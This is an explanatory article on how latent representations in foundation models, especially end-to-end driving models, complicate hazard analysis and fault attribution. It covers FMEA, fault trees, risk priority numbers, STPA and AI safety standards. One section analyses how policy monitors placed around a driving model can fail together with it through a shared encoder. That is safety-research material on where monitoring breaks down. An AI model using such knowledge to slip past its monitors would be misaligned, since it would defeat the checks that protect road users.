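# Latent representations in foundation models and the difficulty of finding hazards and attributing faults

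## What latent representations, hazards and faults are

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Large language models, which produce text, are the most familiar kind. Others also take in camera images, and some control a robot or a car. Between input and output, the model computes long lists of numbers, and the pattern of those numbers is its latent representation of the input. "Latent" means only that users do not normally see it.

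Safety engineering is much older than foundation models and developed around machines made of parts. Engineers list the parts, work out how each can fail, and after an accident look for the part that failed. A latent representation has no labelled parts, so it is hard to foresee how a foundation model might cause harm and to establish afterwards why it did. Reliability engineers work on this problem, as do interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks compute internally.

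### From input to output

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network built from a stack of near-identical layers. Given the prompt "The traffic light turned", software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one in a table of learned values. This prompt has four tokens, so it becomes four vectors, each typically thousands of numbers long.

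Each layer then processes these vectors with an attention block and a feedforward block. The attention block moves information between positions in the text. At each position, it computes a "query" vector and compares it with the "key" vectors at that position and all earlier ones. It turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to 1, then uses those weights to add up a third set of vectors, the "values". In the example, a large weight on "light" would carry information about the traffic light to the last position, where the model predicts the next word. The feedforward block, also called a multilayer perceptron or MLP, handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a learned matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second learned matrix.

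Neither block overwrites the vector; each adds its output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the result as a plain sum. Let h₀ be the starting vector at one position, and let A and M be the outputs of the attention and feedforward blocks. A model with 36 layers then ends up with

h₃₆ = h₀ + (A₁ + M₁) + (A₂ + M₂) + … + (A₃₆ + M₃₆),

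if one leaves out a rescaling step called normalisation. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. As *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the last step, a final matrix converts the finished vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the next token. "Red" presumably scores well. The software appends the chosen token and runs the whole computation again for the one after it.

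An activation is any intermediate number or vector that the network computes for a particular input. The weights are the entries of the network's learned matrices. Training fixes them, and they stay the same from one input to the next.

A vision-language model (VLM) adds a vision encoder in front of the language model. *Focusing on What Matters* (2025) gives a typical example in which an image of 224 × 224 pixels divides into 256 patches of 14 × 14 pixels, and each patch becomes one visual token. That is roughly ten times as many tokens as a written instruction uses. A small network called a projector converts the encoder's vectors into the format the language model accepts, and the transformer then processes patches much as it processes words. No token is reserved for an object such as a pedestrian. A person in the picture may cover twenty patches or half of one, and attention can spread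 information about that person to other positions in the sequence.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) produces movements. *Action-aware Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Manipulation* (2025) outlines the common design, in which the language model emits special action tokens and software converts them into seven numbers that specify the robot's action. NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo works differently. According to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026), it receives the four latest images from each of four cameras, a text prompt and the car's recent path, and returns written reasoning and a future trajectory.

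A separate network, the action expert, produces that trajectory by starting from random noise and refining it step by step. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that each layer of the action expert guides this refinement by attending to the keys and values that the corresponding layer of the VLM has stored. These come from the images, the prompt and the car's past motion as well as the written reasoning. The text that a human can check is therefore only part of what shapes the trajectory, and this design does not guarantee that the trajectory will match the text.

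### Four words for things going wrong

Everyday English uses "hazard", "fault", "error" and "failure" almost interchangeably. Engineers don't, and the differences matter once the machine is a neural network.

A hazard is a property of the whole system in its environment. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, defines it as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss under particular worst-case environmental conditions. Losses include death, injury, property damage and pollution. A car moving at speed without working brakes is in a hazardous state even on an empty road, where it may cause no harm.

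The terms failure, error and fault come from dependability research, the branch of computing concerned with systems people can justifiably trust. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) set the definitions that much of the field still uses. A failure is an event at the system's boundary in which the service users receive departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

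According to Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, activation turns a fault into an error, and propagation turns the error into a failure. (Activation here is an event, unrelated to a network's activations.) A fault does not always lead to a failure. It may lie dormant for years if nothing activates it, and an error may disappear when the system overwrites the bad value or a redundant part compensates for it.

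In these definitions, correct service means doing what the system is for, which may differ from what its specification says. A system can follow its specification exactly and still fail, in which case the fault lies in the specification. The word "adjudged" means that somebody has to decide what counts as the cause, and others can dispute that decision.

### A broken wire and a missed pedestrian

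Suppose a car has an electric brake, and the wire between the pedal and the brake actuator has snapped. The broken wire is the fault, and it stays dormant until the driver presses the pedal. The fault then becomes active and causes an error, which is the missing voltage at the actuator. The failure is that the car does not slow down. A mechanic can check each link in this chain, because the circuit diagram gives the expected voltage, a meter shows that it is missing, and a new wire restores the brake.

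Now suppose a VLA drives the car, a pedestrian steps out, and the trajectory runs straight on. The failure is the same, and so is the hazard, a moving car that does not brake for what is in front of it. What differs is everything underneath. Somewhere in the activations there was presumably an error, but no diagram gives the correct value of any activation, so there is nothing to hold a measurement against. As for the fault, an investigator has candidates in at least six places:

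- The training data may contain too few people like this one. Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues (2025), in *HySAFE-AI*, a safety analysis of a reference driving model, list a stale dataset with no e-scooters in it, along with label errors and miscalibrated sensors.
- The training objective may reward the wrong thing. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* gives two objectives for Alpamayo, one for reproducing reference reasoning and one for reproducing reference actions. Neither has a term for hitting somebody. Unless another stage of training supplies one, a deviation of a given size costs as much on an empty road as it does beside a pedestrian.
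- The weights may combine badly. Ko (2026), in *From Concepts to Actual Causes*, simulates a toy robot in which one internal variable switches on whenever a person is in view and would trigger braking, while another blocks that braking during a task. By design the blocking variable is always on. The robot encodes the person correctly throughout and still comes within 0.3 metres after 1.7 seconds.
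- The numerical precision may be too low. To fit a model onto a car's hardware, engineers often store its weights and activations with fewer bits, a step called quantisation. Among the possible results, Pitale and colleagues list road boundaries that go undetected in unusual light.
- The serving software, which prepares the inputs and runs the model, may be at fault. It might deliver a camera frame late or swap the left and right views, and the model would then compute faithfully on the wrong pictures.
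- The operating conditions may be outside anything in the training data, as in a heavy snowstorm or a dust storm.

None of these is a broken part. Hardware can break too, but the car may drive on even when every chip is multiplying correctly and every weight holds exactly the value that training gave it. The bug in the serving software is most like the snapped wire, since a programmer can point to a line of code and correct it, but even there nothing has worn out or come loose.

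The 2004 taxonomy covers all six. Besides physical faults, Avižienis and colleagues recognise development faults, which people or their tools introduce while building the system, and interaction faults, which come from outside during use and include wrong configuration settings. But the taxonomy cannot be used to single out one of the six. On its definitions, an external fault causes an error only where an internal weakness already exists, so the snowstorm and the gap in the training data both contributed to the collision. The developers could have prevented it by collecting pictures of snow, or the operator by keeping the car off the road.

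Avižienis and colleagues also observe that most development faults left in large, complex software are "elusive", meaning that they are very hard to reproduce because they become active only under rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. They were describing conventional programs, but a model whose behaviour can depend on the exact pixels of sixteen images seems at least as likely to have such faults.

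### Listing the ways to fail

Engineers developed two standard methods for analyzing machines like the one with the wire. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst takes each part in turn, lists the ways it can fail (its failure modes), and works out how each failure would affect the system.

Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, written for NASA, give an example with two amplifiers in parallel, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. For one amplifier the table looks like this:

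| Failure mode | Share of failures | Effect on the system | Chance of system failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open circuit | 90% | None, because the other amplifier carries on | None from this failure alone |
| Short circuit | 5% | System fails | 5 in 100,000 |
| 28 other modes together | 5% | Counted as system failure, to be cautious | 5 in 100,000 |

Together, the two amplifiers give a probability of system failure of 20 in 100,000, or 1 in 5,000. If the analysts had assumed that any amplifier failure brings the system down, their estimate would have been 1 in 500, ten times worse. The lower estimate comes entirely from knowing how amplifiers fail and how often they fail in each way. However, an FMEA considers failures only one at a time, not in combination.

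Fault tree analysis (FTA) works backward from one unwanted event. The analyst writes down its immediate causes, then the immediate causes of those, and so on down to basic events such as the failure of a single component. An OR gate joins causes when any one is enough, and an AND gate joins causes that must all occur. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise the analyst to "think myopically". If no water comes out of a tap, the analyst first asks whether the tap is blocked or no water is reaching it, and only much later whether the water company has shut off the supply.

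For the electric brake, take the top event "the car does not slow when the driver presses the pedal". Suppose it happens if the wire is broken, OR if the main battery AND the backup battery are both dead. The tree then has two minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of basic events that produce the top event: the wire alone, and the two batteries together. If the wire has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being broken and each battery a 1 in 100 chance of being dead, the estimate is

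0.0001 + (0.01 × 0.01) = 0.0002,

or 1 in 5,000. The cut sets are often more useful than the total, because they show that one snapped wire is enough to disable the brake.

The multiplication holds only if the batteries fail independently. If one freezing night can kill both, the true probability that both fail is much higher. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of identical valves that share a manufacturing defect. They also stress that a fault tree is never complete, because it covers only a single top event and the contributing faults that the analyst considers realistic.

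Both methods work only if someone can name the parts and say how each one fails, so Pitale and colleagues argue that neither fits a foundation model without changes.

### Before the accident and after it

Hazard identification takes place before anything has gone wrong. For NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, the aim is a comprehensive list of hazards and their causal factors, from which engineers derive safety requirements. The task fails if the list leaves out a hazard, because a single omission can kill someone. The list can still be worth making even if many of the hazards on it never occur.

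Fault attribution starts from a specific failure that has already happened, such as a car not braking for a pedestrian. The investigator has to establish which fault caused that failure and where the fault was. Completeness matters little, because a list of everything that could have stopped the car from braking is only a starting point from which the investigator rules out causes.

Safety engineers sometimes use separate methods to find hazards and to attribute faults. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) presents STPA as a way to find inadequate control in a system, and a related method, CAST, as a way to find the inadequate control behind a past accident. Fault tree analysis (FTA) is used for both, which can cause confusion. It always reasons backward from an event to its causes, but the event may be hypothetical. Engineers who draw the brake tree while designing a car are identifying hazards.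 If they use the same tree after a crash to check the wire and the batteries, they are attributing a fault.

Finding hazards in a neural network and attributing faults to it also require different kinds of evidence. Ko points out that interpretability methods mostly aim at general claims about what a model encodes or does across many inputs, whereas investigating an incident means explaining one run. Knowing that a driving model usually encodes pedestrians helps with listing hazards, but it does not establish why a car failed to brake on a particular occasion.

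### Every number is readable

Anyone who runs a foundation model on their own machines can record every activation it computes, exactly and for any input, so the common term "black box" is misleading. With 36 layers, 1,000 positions and vectors of 4,096 numbers (a plausible size), the residual stream alone comes to about 147 million numbers for one pass. Storing them is cheap, but it is difficult to know what they mean and what depends on them.

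Individual numbers in a latent representation often lack a single clear meaning. Inside the feedforward blocks, one number often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts, possibly because models pack in more features than they have dimensions. In the residual stream, Barez and colleagues explain, no operation singles out the individual coordinates. One could rotate the whole coordinate system, adjust the weights to match, and get the same behaviour from entirely different numbers. So the 1,203rd entry of the vector is not a signal in the way that the voltage at terminal 4 is. If the model encodes "pedestrian ahead" at all, it may do so as a direction that runs through thousands of entries, and someone has to find that direction.

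Dependence is hard to trace for a related reason. A circuit diagram shows which components a wire feeds, but the components of a transformer all read from the same vector, the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes this stream as the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. A change to it after layer 10 of 36 therefore enters the input of all 26 later layers, at that position and, through attention, at later ones. Most components in those layers may hardly respond. The wiring does not show which ones do, so researchers have to change the activation, run the model again and see what changes.

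Even disabling a suspected component can mislead researchers, because another component may then produce the same outcome. Avižienis and colleagues remarked in 2004 that it is difficult, if not impossible, to build a system without some unintentional redundancy. Barez and colleagues report that an analysis of a transformer may find a real causal pathway for a behaviour and miss others that contribute to it.

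## Hazard analyses done on paper for end-to-end models

An end-to-end driving model turns camera images into a trajectory inside one trained network. Older self-driving software used separate programs to detect objects, predict their movements, plan a path and steer, so an analyst could study them one at a time. Pitale and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, examined what happens to FMEA and fault tree analysis when a single network replaces those programs. They drew up a driving model, listed ways it could fail, scored each one and proposed remedies, but ran no experiments on the model or the remedies.

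They give three premises for thinking that the two methods do not fit:

- FMEA and fault trees deal in discrete states, such as working and failed. A foundation model computes with continuous numbers, so a failure appears as a statistical deviation.
- Both methods rely on a traceable chain from cause to effect. In a network where millions of parameters interact, there is no clear chain.
- Both methods assume that a system's behaviour is stable over time. A foundation model's behaviour changes with the sequence of inputs and with the surroundings.

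Taken literally, these premises would rule out any FMEA of a foundation model. Pitale and colleagues go on to write one, so they presumably mean something weaker.

### How far the premises hold

Engineers have long applied FMEA to hardware whose properties vary continuously, such as resistors that drift and brake pads that wear thin. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) includes wear and "out of tolerance" among its examples of failure modes. The engineer picks a limit, say 3 millimetres of brake pad, and treats anything thinner as failed. Continuity alone therefore can't be the obstacle to applying FMEA to end-to-end models.

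Engineers cannot set limits on a latent representation, because nobody can specify correct values for its activations. The size of a shift in those activations may also be a poor guide to its effect, since a large shift in one direction might leave the trajectory unchanged while a small one in another removes the pedestrian from the representation. Engineers can, however, set limits on the output, such as requiring the trajectory to stay at least a metre and a half from any person.

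The phrase "statistical deviation" suits a statement about many runs, such as that a model misses more pedestrians at dusk than at noon, but it fits a single collision less well because a collision is a discrete event.

The weakest premise, as worded, is Pitale and colleagues' claim that traceable cause-effect relationships "do not exist" in these networks. Once the weights, the input and any random noise are fixed, each activation is calculated from earlier ones. But the network seems to lack a short causal chain. Thousands of small contributions may reach the trajectory by different routes, some of them backups for others. That would make a fault tree impractical, because the analyst has to write a handful of immediate causes under each event.

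The difference between absent causes and hidden ones matters in practice because better experiments might find a hidden cause, while nobody could ever attribute a failure to a cause that didn't exist. HySAFE-AI depends on causes being findable. Pitale and colleagues require that the analyst can see enough of the architecture to identify paths along which failures spread, and they name a cause in every row of their FMEA.

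A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed, so its behaviour changes in response to the road. Conventional software also behaves differently from one request to the next, and an FMEA can handle a few contexts by giving each its own row, such as braking on a dry road and braking on ice. But a camera-driven model operates in too many contexts for any worksheet to list.

The model does change over time when the developer replaces its weights, as Pitale and colleagues propose. To remedy out-of-date training data, they would keep collecting new cases and send updated models to cars over the air. They ask that an update not make the model perform worse. But a particular failure can become more common even if average performance holds steady, so each update puts the previous FMEA in some doubt.

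### A driving model on a worksheet

For their case study, Pitale and colleagues combined features of two published driving models, GAIA-2 and GenAD, into a reference architecture. An encoder compresses the frames from several cameras into a latent representation, by a factor of 32 in space and 8 in time. A latent denoiser starts from a noisy version and refines it step by step into a representation of how the scene will develop. A U-Net, which processes the scene at several levels of detail, does most of the denoising. Its causal temporal attention relates each moment only to earlier ones, which helps predict how other road users will move.

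A small planner network uses the resulting features to compute the car's future positions, for example six waypoints. A decoder can also turn the latent representation back into video, and a text-conditioning block takes in written commands.

This gives the analyst something to put in the "part" column, even if the parts are large blocks of a network trained as a whole. The analyst then asks how each block can fail, using standard FMEA prompts called guidewords, such as "missing value" or "value too high". Pitale and colleagues pair each guideword with a general type of AI failure and then with an example of that failure on the road. A hallucination counts as an "incorrect value" and might appear as a phantom pedestrian. A planner that does not account for physics produces a value that is too high or too low, such as a 90-degree turn at highway speed.

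The prompts help an analyst consider every block, but they are less useful for telling failures apart. Six of the worksheet's eight rows include "incorrect value", which is little help when nobody knows the denoiser's correct values. Two rows also have the same visible result, phantom pedestrians, which may come from storing the denoiser's activations with too few bits or from the model treating an unfamiliar scene as the nearest familiar one. If a car braked for a phantom pedestrian, an investigator could not use the worksheet to tell which of the two was the cause.

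### From 252 to 63

To decide which failures to tackle first, the analyst gives each one three scores from 1 to 10. Severity is 10 for the worst consequences, occurrence is 10 for the most frequent failures, and detection is 10 for the failures hardest to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number, or RPN.

Pitale and colleagues gave phantom objects from the quantised denoiser a severity score of 9, because a false detection could trigger an emergency manoeuvre and cause a serious accident. They set the occurrence score at 7, because unfamiliar inputs often cause problems, and the detection score at 4, because the phantoms can look plausible. These scores give an RPN of 9 × 7 × 4 = 252. After adding a monitor that estimates the model's uncertainty and allows for the effects of quantisation, they lowered the detection score to 1, which reduces the RPN to 9 × 7 × 1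 = 63.

| Failure | Proposed remedy | RPN before | RPN after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom objects, quantised denoiser | Monitor calibrated for quantisation | 9 × 7 × 4 = 252 | 63 |
| Wrong prediction of others' movements | Consistency checks on trajectories | 9 × 7 × 4 = 252 | 63 |
| Out-of-date training data | Continual data collection and updates | 9 × 6 × 4 = 216 | 54 |
| Phantom objects, denoiser in general | Uncertainty estimates | 9 × 6 × 3 = 162 | 54 |
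| Missed road edges, quantised U-Net | Quantisation-aware training | 10 × 5 × 3 = 150 | 50 |
| Physically impossible manoeuvre | Safety value function | 10 × 5 × 3 = 150 | 50 |
| Misunderstood command | Learned verifier | 10 × 5 × 2 = 100 | 50 |
| Corrupted training data | Data checks and cleaning | 10 × 4 × 2 = 80 | 40 |

Every remedy lowers the detection score to 1 and leaves the severity and occurrence scores unchanged. This is normal for severity, because a phantom pedestrian at highway speed is just as dangerous with or without a monitor. Barsalou notes that lowering severity usually requires a different design concept.

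The unchanged occurrence scores are harder to understand. Quantisation-aware training simulates the effects of low precision during training so that the model loses less accuracy later. If it works, it should make missed road edges rarer, but it gives nobody a new way to notice them. Lowering occurrence from 5 to 2 would have produced a similar RPN, 10 × 2 × 3 = 60, but it would have been a different claim, which engineers could test in a different way. Crediting all the improvement to detection is also weak, since *FMEA* (1997), a quick-reference guide for practitioners, lists detection as the "last option".

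All of these scores are expert judgements. Phantoms have a detection score of 1, which means that a monitor will almost certainly catch them, although Pitale and colleagues describe them as plausible enough to be hard to spot. Only measurements on recorded runs could show whether a monitor catches them that reliably.

Detection may also mean something different here than in an ordinary FMEA. *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011) describes it as the difficulty of finding a problem in advance, for example while engineers are still designing the vehicle. A policy monitor works while the car is moving. An alarm half a second before a collision is much less useful than finding a defect during design, and the car still needs a safe action to take when the alarm sounds.

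### Why the multiplication is doubtful

A drop from 252 to 63 can't be read as a 75% reduction in risk, even if every score is right, because the scores are ranks. They order the categories without fixing the distances between them, so a severity of 10 is worse than a 5 but not necessarily twice as bad. Wheeler points out that multiplication makes sense only for quantities with equal steps and a true zero, such as lengths.

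The ranking in the table depends heavily on the numbers used to label the categories. If engineers had labelled the top severity category 11 instead of 10, the order of the categories would be the same, but missed road edges would score 11 × 5 × 3 = 165 and move ahead of phantom objects from the general denoiser, at 162, in the order of work.

Multiplying can also give a serious problem and a trivial one the same number. Barsalou compares a life-threatening failure that engineers can easily detect (10 × 6 × 2) with a failure that customers hardly notice but is very hard to detect (2 × 6 × 10), and both have an RPN of 120. According to Wheeler, the 1,000 possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different RPNs, some of which come from as many as 24 combinations.

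He proposes that engineers sort by severity first, then by occurrence, and use detection only to break ties. Applying that rule to the eight failures above swaps the two halves of the list. Corrupted training data, which was last with an RPN of 80, moves ahead of the quantised denoiser. It is debatable whether this order is better, since it depends on the small difference between a severity of 9 and one of 10. But when priorities change this much with the sorting rule, the analysis is an unreliable guide to which failures are most dangerous.

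The car industry has partly switched to an alternative called action priority, which the American and German industry associations introduced in a joint 2019 handbook. Engineers look up the three scores in a table that gives a priority of high, medium or low. Severity counts most and detection least. In the version that Barsalou reproduces, all eight failures start at high. After the remedies, the four with a severity of 10 drop to medium. The other four stay at high, including the quantised denoiser, because a severity of 9 and an occurrence of 7 give a high priority whatever the detection score.

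The same remedies give quite a different result when the RPN has a cut-off of 100. Seven of the eight failures reach 100 before the remedies are applied, and none does afterwards. Barsalou advises against using this cut-off but says some customers impose it.

Probabilistic risk analysis uses a form of multiplication that avoids these objections. The engineer multiplies how often each bad event happens per year by the harm it does, and adds up the results. Both quantities have units, so the total is meaningful. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, consider the method impractical for software built on large language models, because nobody can list all the bad events or put reliable numbers on them. A latent denoiser has no known failure rate, unlike the amplifiers in NASA's example. This lack of numbers is a good reason to use ranks, as long as engineers treat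 them as ranks. Wheeler objects to the number at the end of an FMEA, but he accepts that going through one before production can reveal something that people have overlooked.

### Adding monitors to the fault tree

In an ordinary fault tree, an end-to-end model would be a single box. Pitale and colleagues break the model down by adding branches for errors in the latent representation and for mistaken predictions of movement. Their tree still contains single points of failure, where one event is enough to produce an unsafe trajectory.

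They therefore place three components around the model. A policy monitor estimates whether the input is unfamiliar and how uncertain the planner is. A safety evaluator applies rules and physics to reject unsafe trajectories. An arbitrator then selects the trajectory with the highest confidence among those that pass both checks. In the revised tree, an unsafe trajectory reaches the road only if the planner produces it and the checks miss it, so what were single-point failures now require failures at two or more points.

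How much safety the AND gate adds depends on whether the planner and the checks fail independently. Suppose that the planner goes wrong once in 1,000 situations and that a monitor, taken by itself, also fails once in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both happen together with probability

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of the failures have a shared cause that defeats planner and monitor at once. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides, call this fraction β and describe the beta-factor model, which engineers commonly use for such cases. It splits each component's failures into a shared part and an independent part. The probability that both fail becomes

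(0.1 × 0.001) + (0.9 × 0.001)² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081 ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in 10,000. That is a hundred times worse than the independent estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the shared term. Even if only 1% of failures are shared, the result is about one in 91,000. Adding a third component of the same kind hardly helps, because the model assumes that a shared cause disables all of them. The answer with β at a tenth would still be about one in 10,000.

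Engineers can estimate β for conventional safety equipment with a 37-question checklist in the functional-safety standard IEC 61508, which gives values from 1% to 10% for sensors and from 0.5% to 5% for the logic units that process their signals. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that the scores behind the checklist seem rather arbitrary. Pitale and colleagues do not estimate β for a driving model and its monitors, and the value of one tenth used above is only an illustration.

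It may not be small. A common-cause failure needs both a root cause and a coupling factor, a property that exposes several components to that cause. Rausand and Lundteigen give the same design, the same software and the same environment as examples. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) likewise stresses the need to identify what couples redundant software in digital control systems. A monitor that reads the planner's latent representation is clearly coupled to the planner, because both depend on the same encoder. If the encoder fails to represent a pedestrian, the planner will not plan to avoid them, and the monitor may not flag the resulting plan.

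One of the slides shows two pressure sensors connected to the same tap. When solids block the tap, both sensors fail, however well made they are. In a fault tree, the blocked tap gets its own box beside the independent failures. Treating a shared encoder the same way gives a tree with two minimal cut sets. One is an independent planner fault together with an independent monitor failure. The other is the encoder error by itself, which is again a single point of failure.

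The worksheet raises another concern. Pitale and colleagues list, as one cause of phantom objects, an unfamiliar input that the model maps onto the nearest familiar one. If that happens before the monitor reads the representation, the monitor could classify as familiar the kind of scene it is meant to flag.

The physics checks are probably more independent for some failures than for others. A rule about tyre grip can reject a 90-degree turn at highway speed without any information about the scene. A rule against hitting people depends on where the people are, and if that information comes from the same encoder and the encoder misses someone, the rule will pass a trajectory that hits them. Separate sensors and separately trained software would reduce this dependence, though heavy snow might still impair both sets of sensors. Extra checks also take computing time, which Pitale and colleagues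 acknowledge may delay the car's response. The arbitrator could also become a single point of failure, since every trajectory now passes through it.

### Analysing commands instead of parts

STPA, the method for finding inadequate control, does not require dividing the model into parts. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies it to advanced AI systems and describes four stages. The analyst first decides which losses to prevent and which hazards could lead to them. The analyst then draws a diagram of who or what controls what, including people and organisations as well as software. The third stage is to examine how each command in the diagram could be unsafe, and the fourth is to work out scenarios that could explain each unsafe command.

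Four questions guide the search for unsafe commands. For a car's command to brake, they might produce these answers:

- The model does not brake although a pedestrian is ahead.
- The model brakes hard for a phantom pedestrian with a truck close behind.
- The model brakes for a real pedestrian, but too late.
- The model starts to brake and releases the brake too soon.

None of this requires access to the model's activations. The analysis identifies the phantom pedestrian again, without mentioning a denoiser or quantisation. It also identifies a premature release of the brake, which the FMEA above does not list. The question about timing is especially useful for a model that produces its trajectory step by step, because a correct answer can arrive too late to be useful.

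STPA also covers accidents in which every component does what its designers intended. Mylius analyses a hypothetical AI company that uses a language model for its own research, with staff and other models supervising the model. A list of component failures would probably omit one scenario in the analysis, in which staff notice a security incident but delay shutting the system down because of commercial pressure to finish the work.

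*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) directly compares FMEA and STPA by applying both to a product that generates images from text. The researchers first held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed 8 people who develop or evaluate such models. They then examined the preparation of training data, the combination of the model with its content filters, and an artist's use of the product. Each analysis took the lead author 10 to 12 hours. Together, the two analyses identified more than 50 possible failures and hazards without details of the image model itself.

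FMEA worked well on data preparation because an analyst can ask how each step of that process might fail. It showed, for example, that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. STPA revealed the same problem, as well as hazards between teams, such as one team sending its filtering requirements to another too late.

Rismani and colleagues left the inside of the image model out of both analyses, and they say its architecture is hard to break into components or to represent as a control structure. So an analyst using STPA can postpone the difficulty with latent representations but not remove it, because in the fourth stage the analyst has to explain why the model would fail to brake.

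In STPA, one standard explanation for an unsafe control action is that the controller has a wrong picture of what it is controlling. An investigator can ask a human driver what she saw, but in an end-to-end model that picture is presumably somewhere in the latent representation. The analyst can write "the model did not register the pedestrian" and derive a sensible requirement from it, such as an emergency brake with its own sensor, but cannot confirm from the diagram that the model would fail this way. Pitale and colleagues make the related criticism that this kind of analysis is less suited to failures that arise within foundation models.

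That limitation may be tolerable for finding hazards, because the requirement for a separate brake makes sense whatever the reason for the failure, but it is serious for attributing a fault. CAST, the related method for past accidents, can use the same diagram, and Mylius suggests that a company that already has an STPA could start an investigation quickly. The investigation might establish that nobody had tested the car at dusk, but it would not show whether the encoder failed to detect the pedestrian or the planner failed to act on the detection.

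The evidence for STPA on AI is limited in other ways too. Mylius analysed a published scenario and recommends a trial on a real system with information from its developers. He accepts that critics may find this qualitative method subjective, but argues that expert judgement may be the best available basis where data are scarce. He does not claim that only STPA could have found his scenarios. Rismani and colleagues checked their findings against published work, but note that predictions of failures that have not yet happened are hard to validate.

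### What the standards ask for

Carmakers are not free to choose whether to analyse such models. In December 2024, ISO, the international standards organisation, published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. The dangers it covers include random hardware errors, systematic errors and "output insufficiencies", where a model's answer is not good enough although nothing has broken. The manufacturer has to be able to argue convincingly that no unreasonable risk remains.

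According to Pitale and colleagues, the document requires safety analysis in every phase of development, but its material on existing analysis techniques is only guidance. ISO states that the document concentrates on machine learning but does not cover the details of specific methods, such as deep neural networks. An engineer is therefore unlikely to find instructions in it for filling in an FMEA row for a latent denoiser. ISO marked the specification for revision on 10 February 2026. Two preliminary projects to replace it, numbered 8800-1 and 8800-2, have the status "abandoned".

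Outside the car industry, the main document is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (January 2024). As a technical report, it describes methods and risk factors without setting requirements. It distinguishes between AI that performs a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. The rule-based safety evaluator in HySAFE-AI falls into the second category and the learned monitors into the first, so engineers would have to justify them in different ways.

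A three-part series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this material into firmer specifications. Part 1 contains requirements, and DIN, the German standards institute, gives its scope as terminology, risk factors, processes, methods and architectures for the same three uses. Engineers are to apply it together with the existing functional-safety standards. Part 2 gives guidance on the same subjects. Part 3, a collection of application examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

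Pitale and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the standards, including those still in preparation, had no specific provisions for foundation models. A manufacturer can therefore be required to analyse the safety of an end-to-end model but have to decide for itself what counts as a part, how to score each part and how far to trust its monitors.

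## Reading what a representation encodes

If a manufacturer has to decide for itself what counts as a part, the smallest candidate is a neuron. In a feedforward block, a neuron is one of the numbers the nonlinear function outputs. It resembles a part in that it has a fixed place in the network, anyone can record its value, and a programmer can set it to zero. But unlike a brake wire, which carries one signal, a neuron often carries several, and then nobody can write down what it is for.

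A common explanation is superposition. On this account, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, nearly perpendicular to the others. The directions can't all be exactly perpendicular, because a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. The overlap makes features interfere with one another.

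### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose that two neurons have to store three features: pedestrian, cyclist and dog. The widest even spacing in a plane is 120 degrees, which gives three directions of length 1:

pedestrian = (1, 0)
cyclist = (−0.5, 0.87)
dog = (−0.5, −0.87)

A feature's reading is the dot product of the activation and that feature's direction, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Each direction's dot product is 1 with itself and −0.5 with either of the other two. In this example, the later layers react to any reading above 0.6.

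| In view | Activation | Pedestrian reading | Cyclist reading | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | Pedestrian |
| Cyclist | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | Cyclist |
| Pedestrian and cyclist | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Neither |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | None |

The detector recognizes a pedestrian or a cyclist alone but misses both when they appear together. When a dog is also present, the vectors for the three cancel, leaving the same activation as an empty road.

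An analyst could still write an FMEA for the two neurons. If the first is stuck at zero, a lone pedestrian reads 0 and goes undetected, while a lone cyclist or dog reads 0.75 and is still detected. If the second is stuck at zero, the pedestrian is unaffected and the other two read 0.25. Both rows are correct, but neither covers the failure when a pedestrian is beside a cyclist, because both neurons are working perfectly. Treating features as the parts doesn't help much, since each feature passes its own test. The failure occurs when two features are present together, and 10,000 features make about 50 million pairs.

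Real models have far more dimensions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.016, so one extra feature hardly affects a reading. But if 100 other features are active at full strength in random directions, their combined interference is typically about 0.16, and a reading that should be 1 drops below 0.6 roughly once in 190 cases. Trained directions are not random, and training presumably separates features that often occur together. If so, the worst interference would remain in unusual combinations of features, which road tests are least likely to include.

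### Sparse autoencoders

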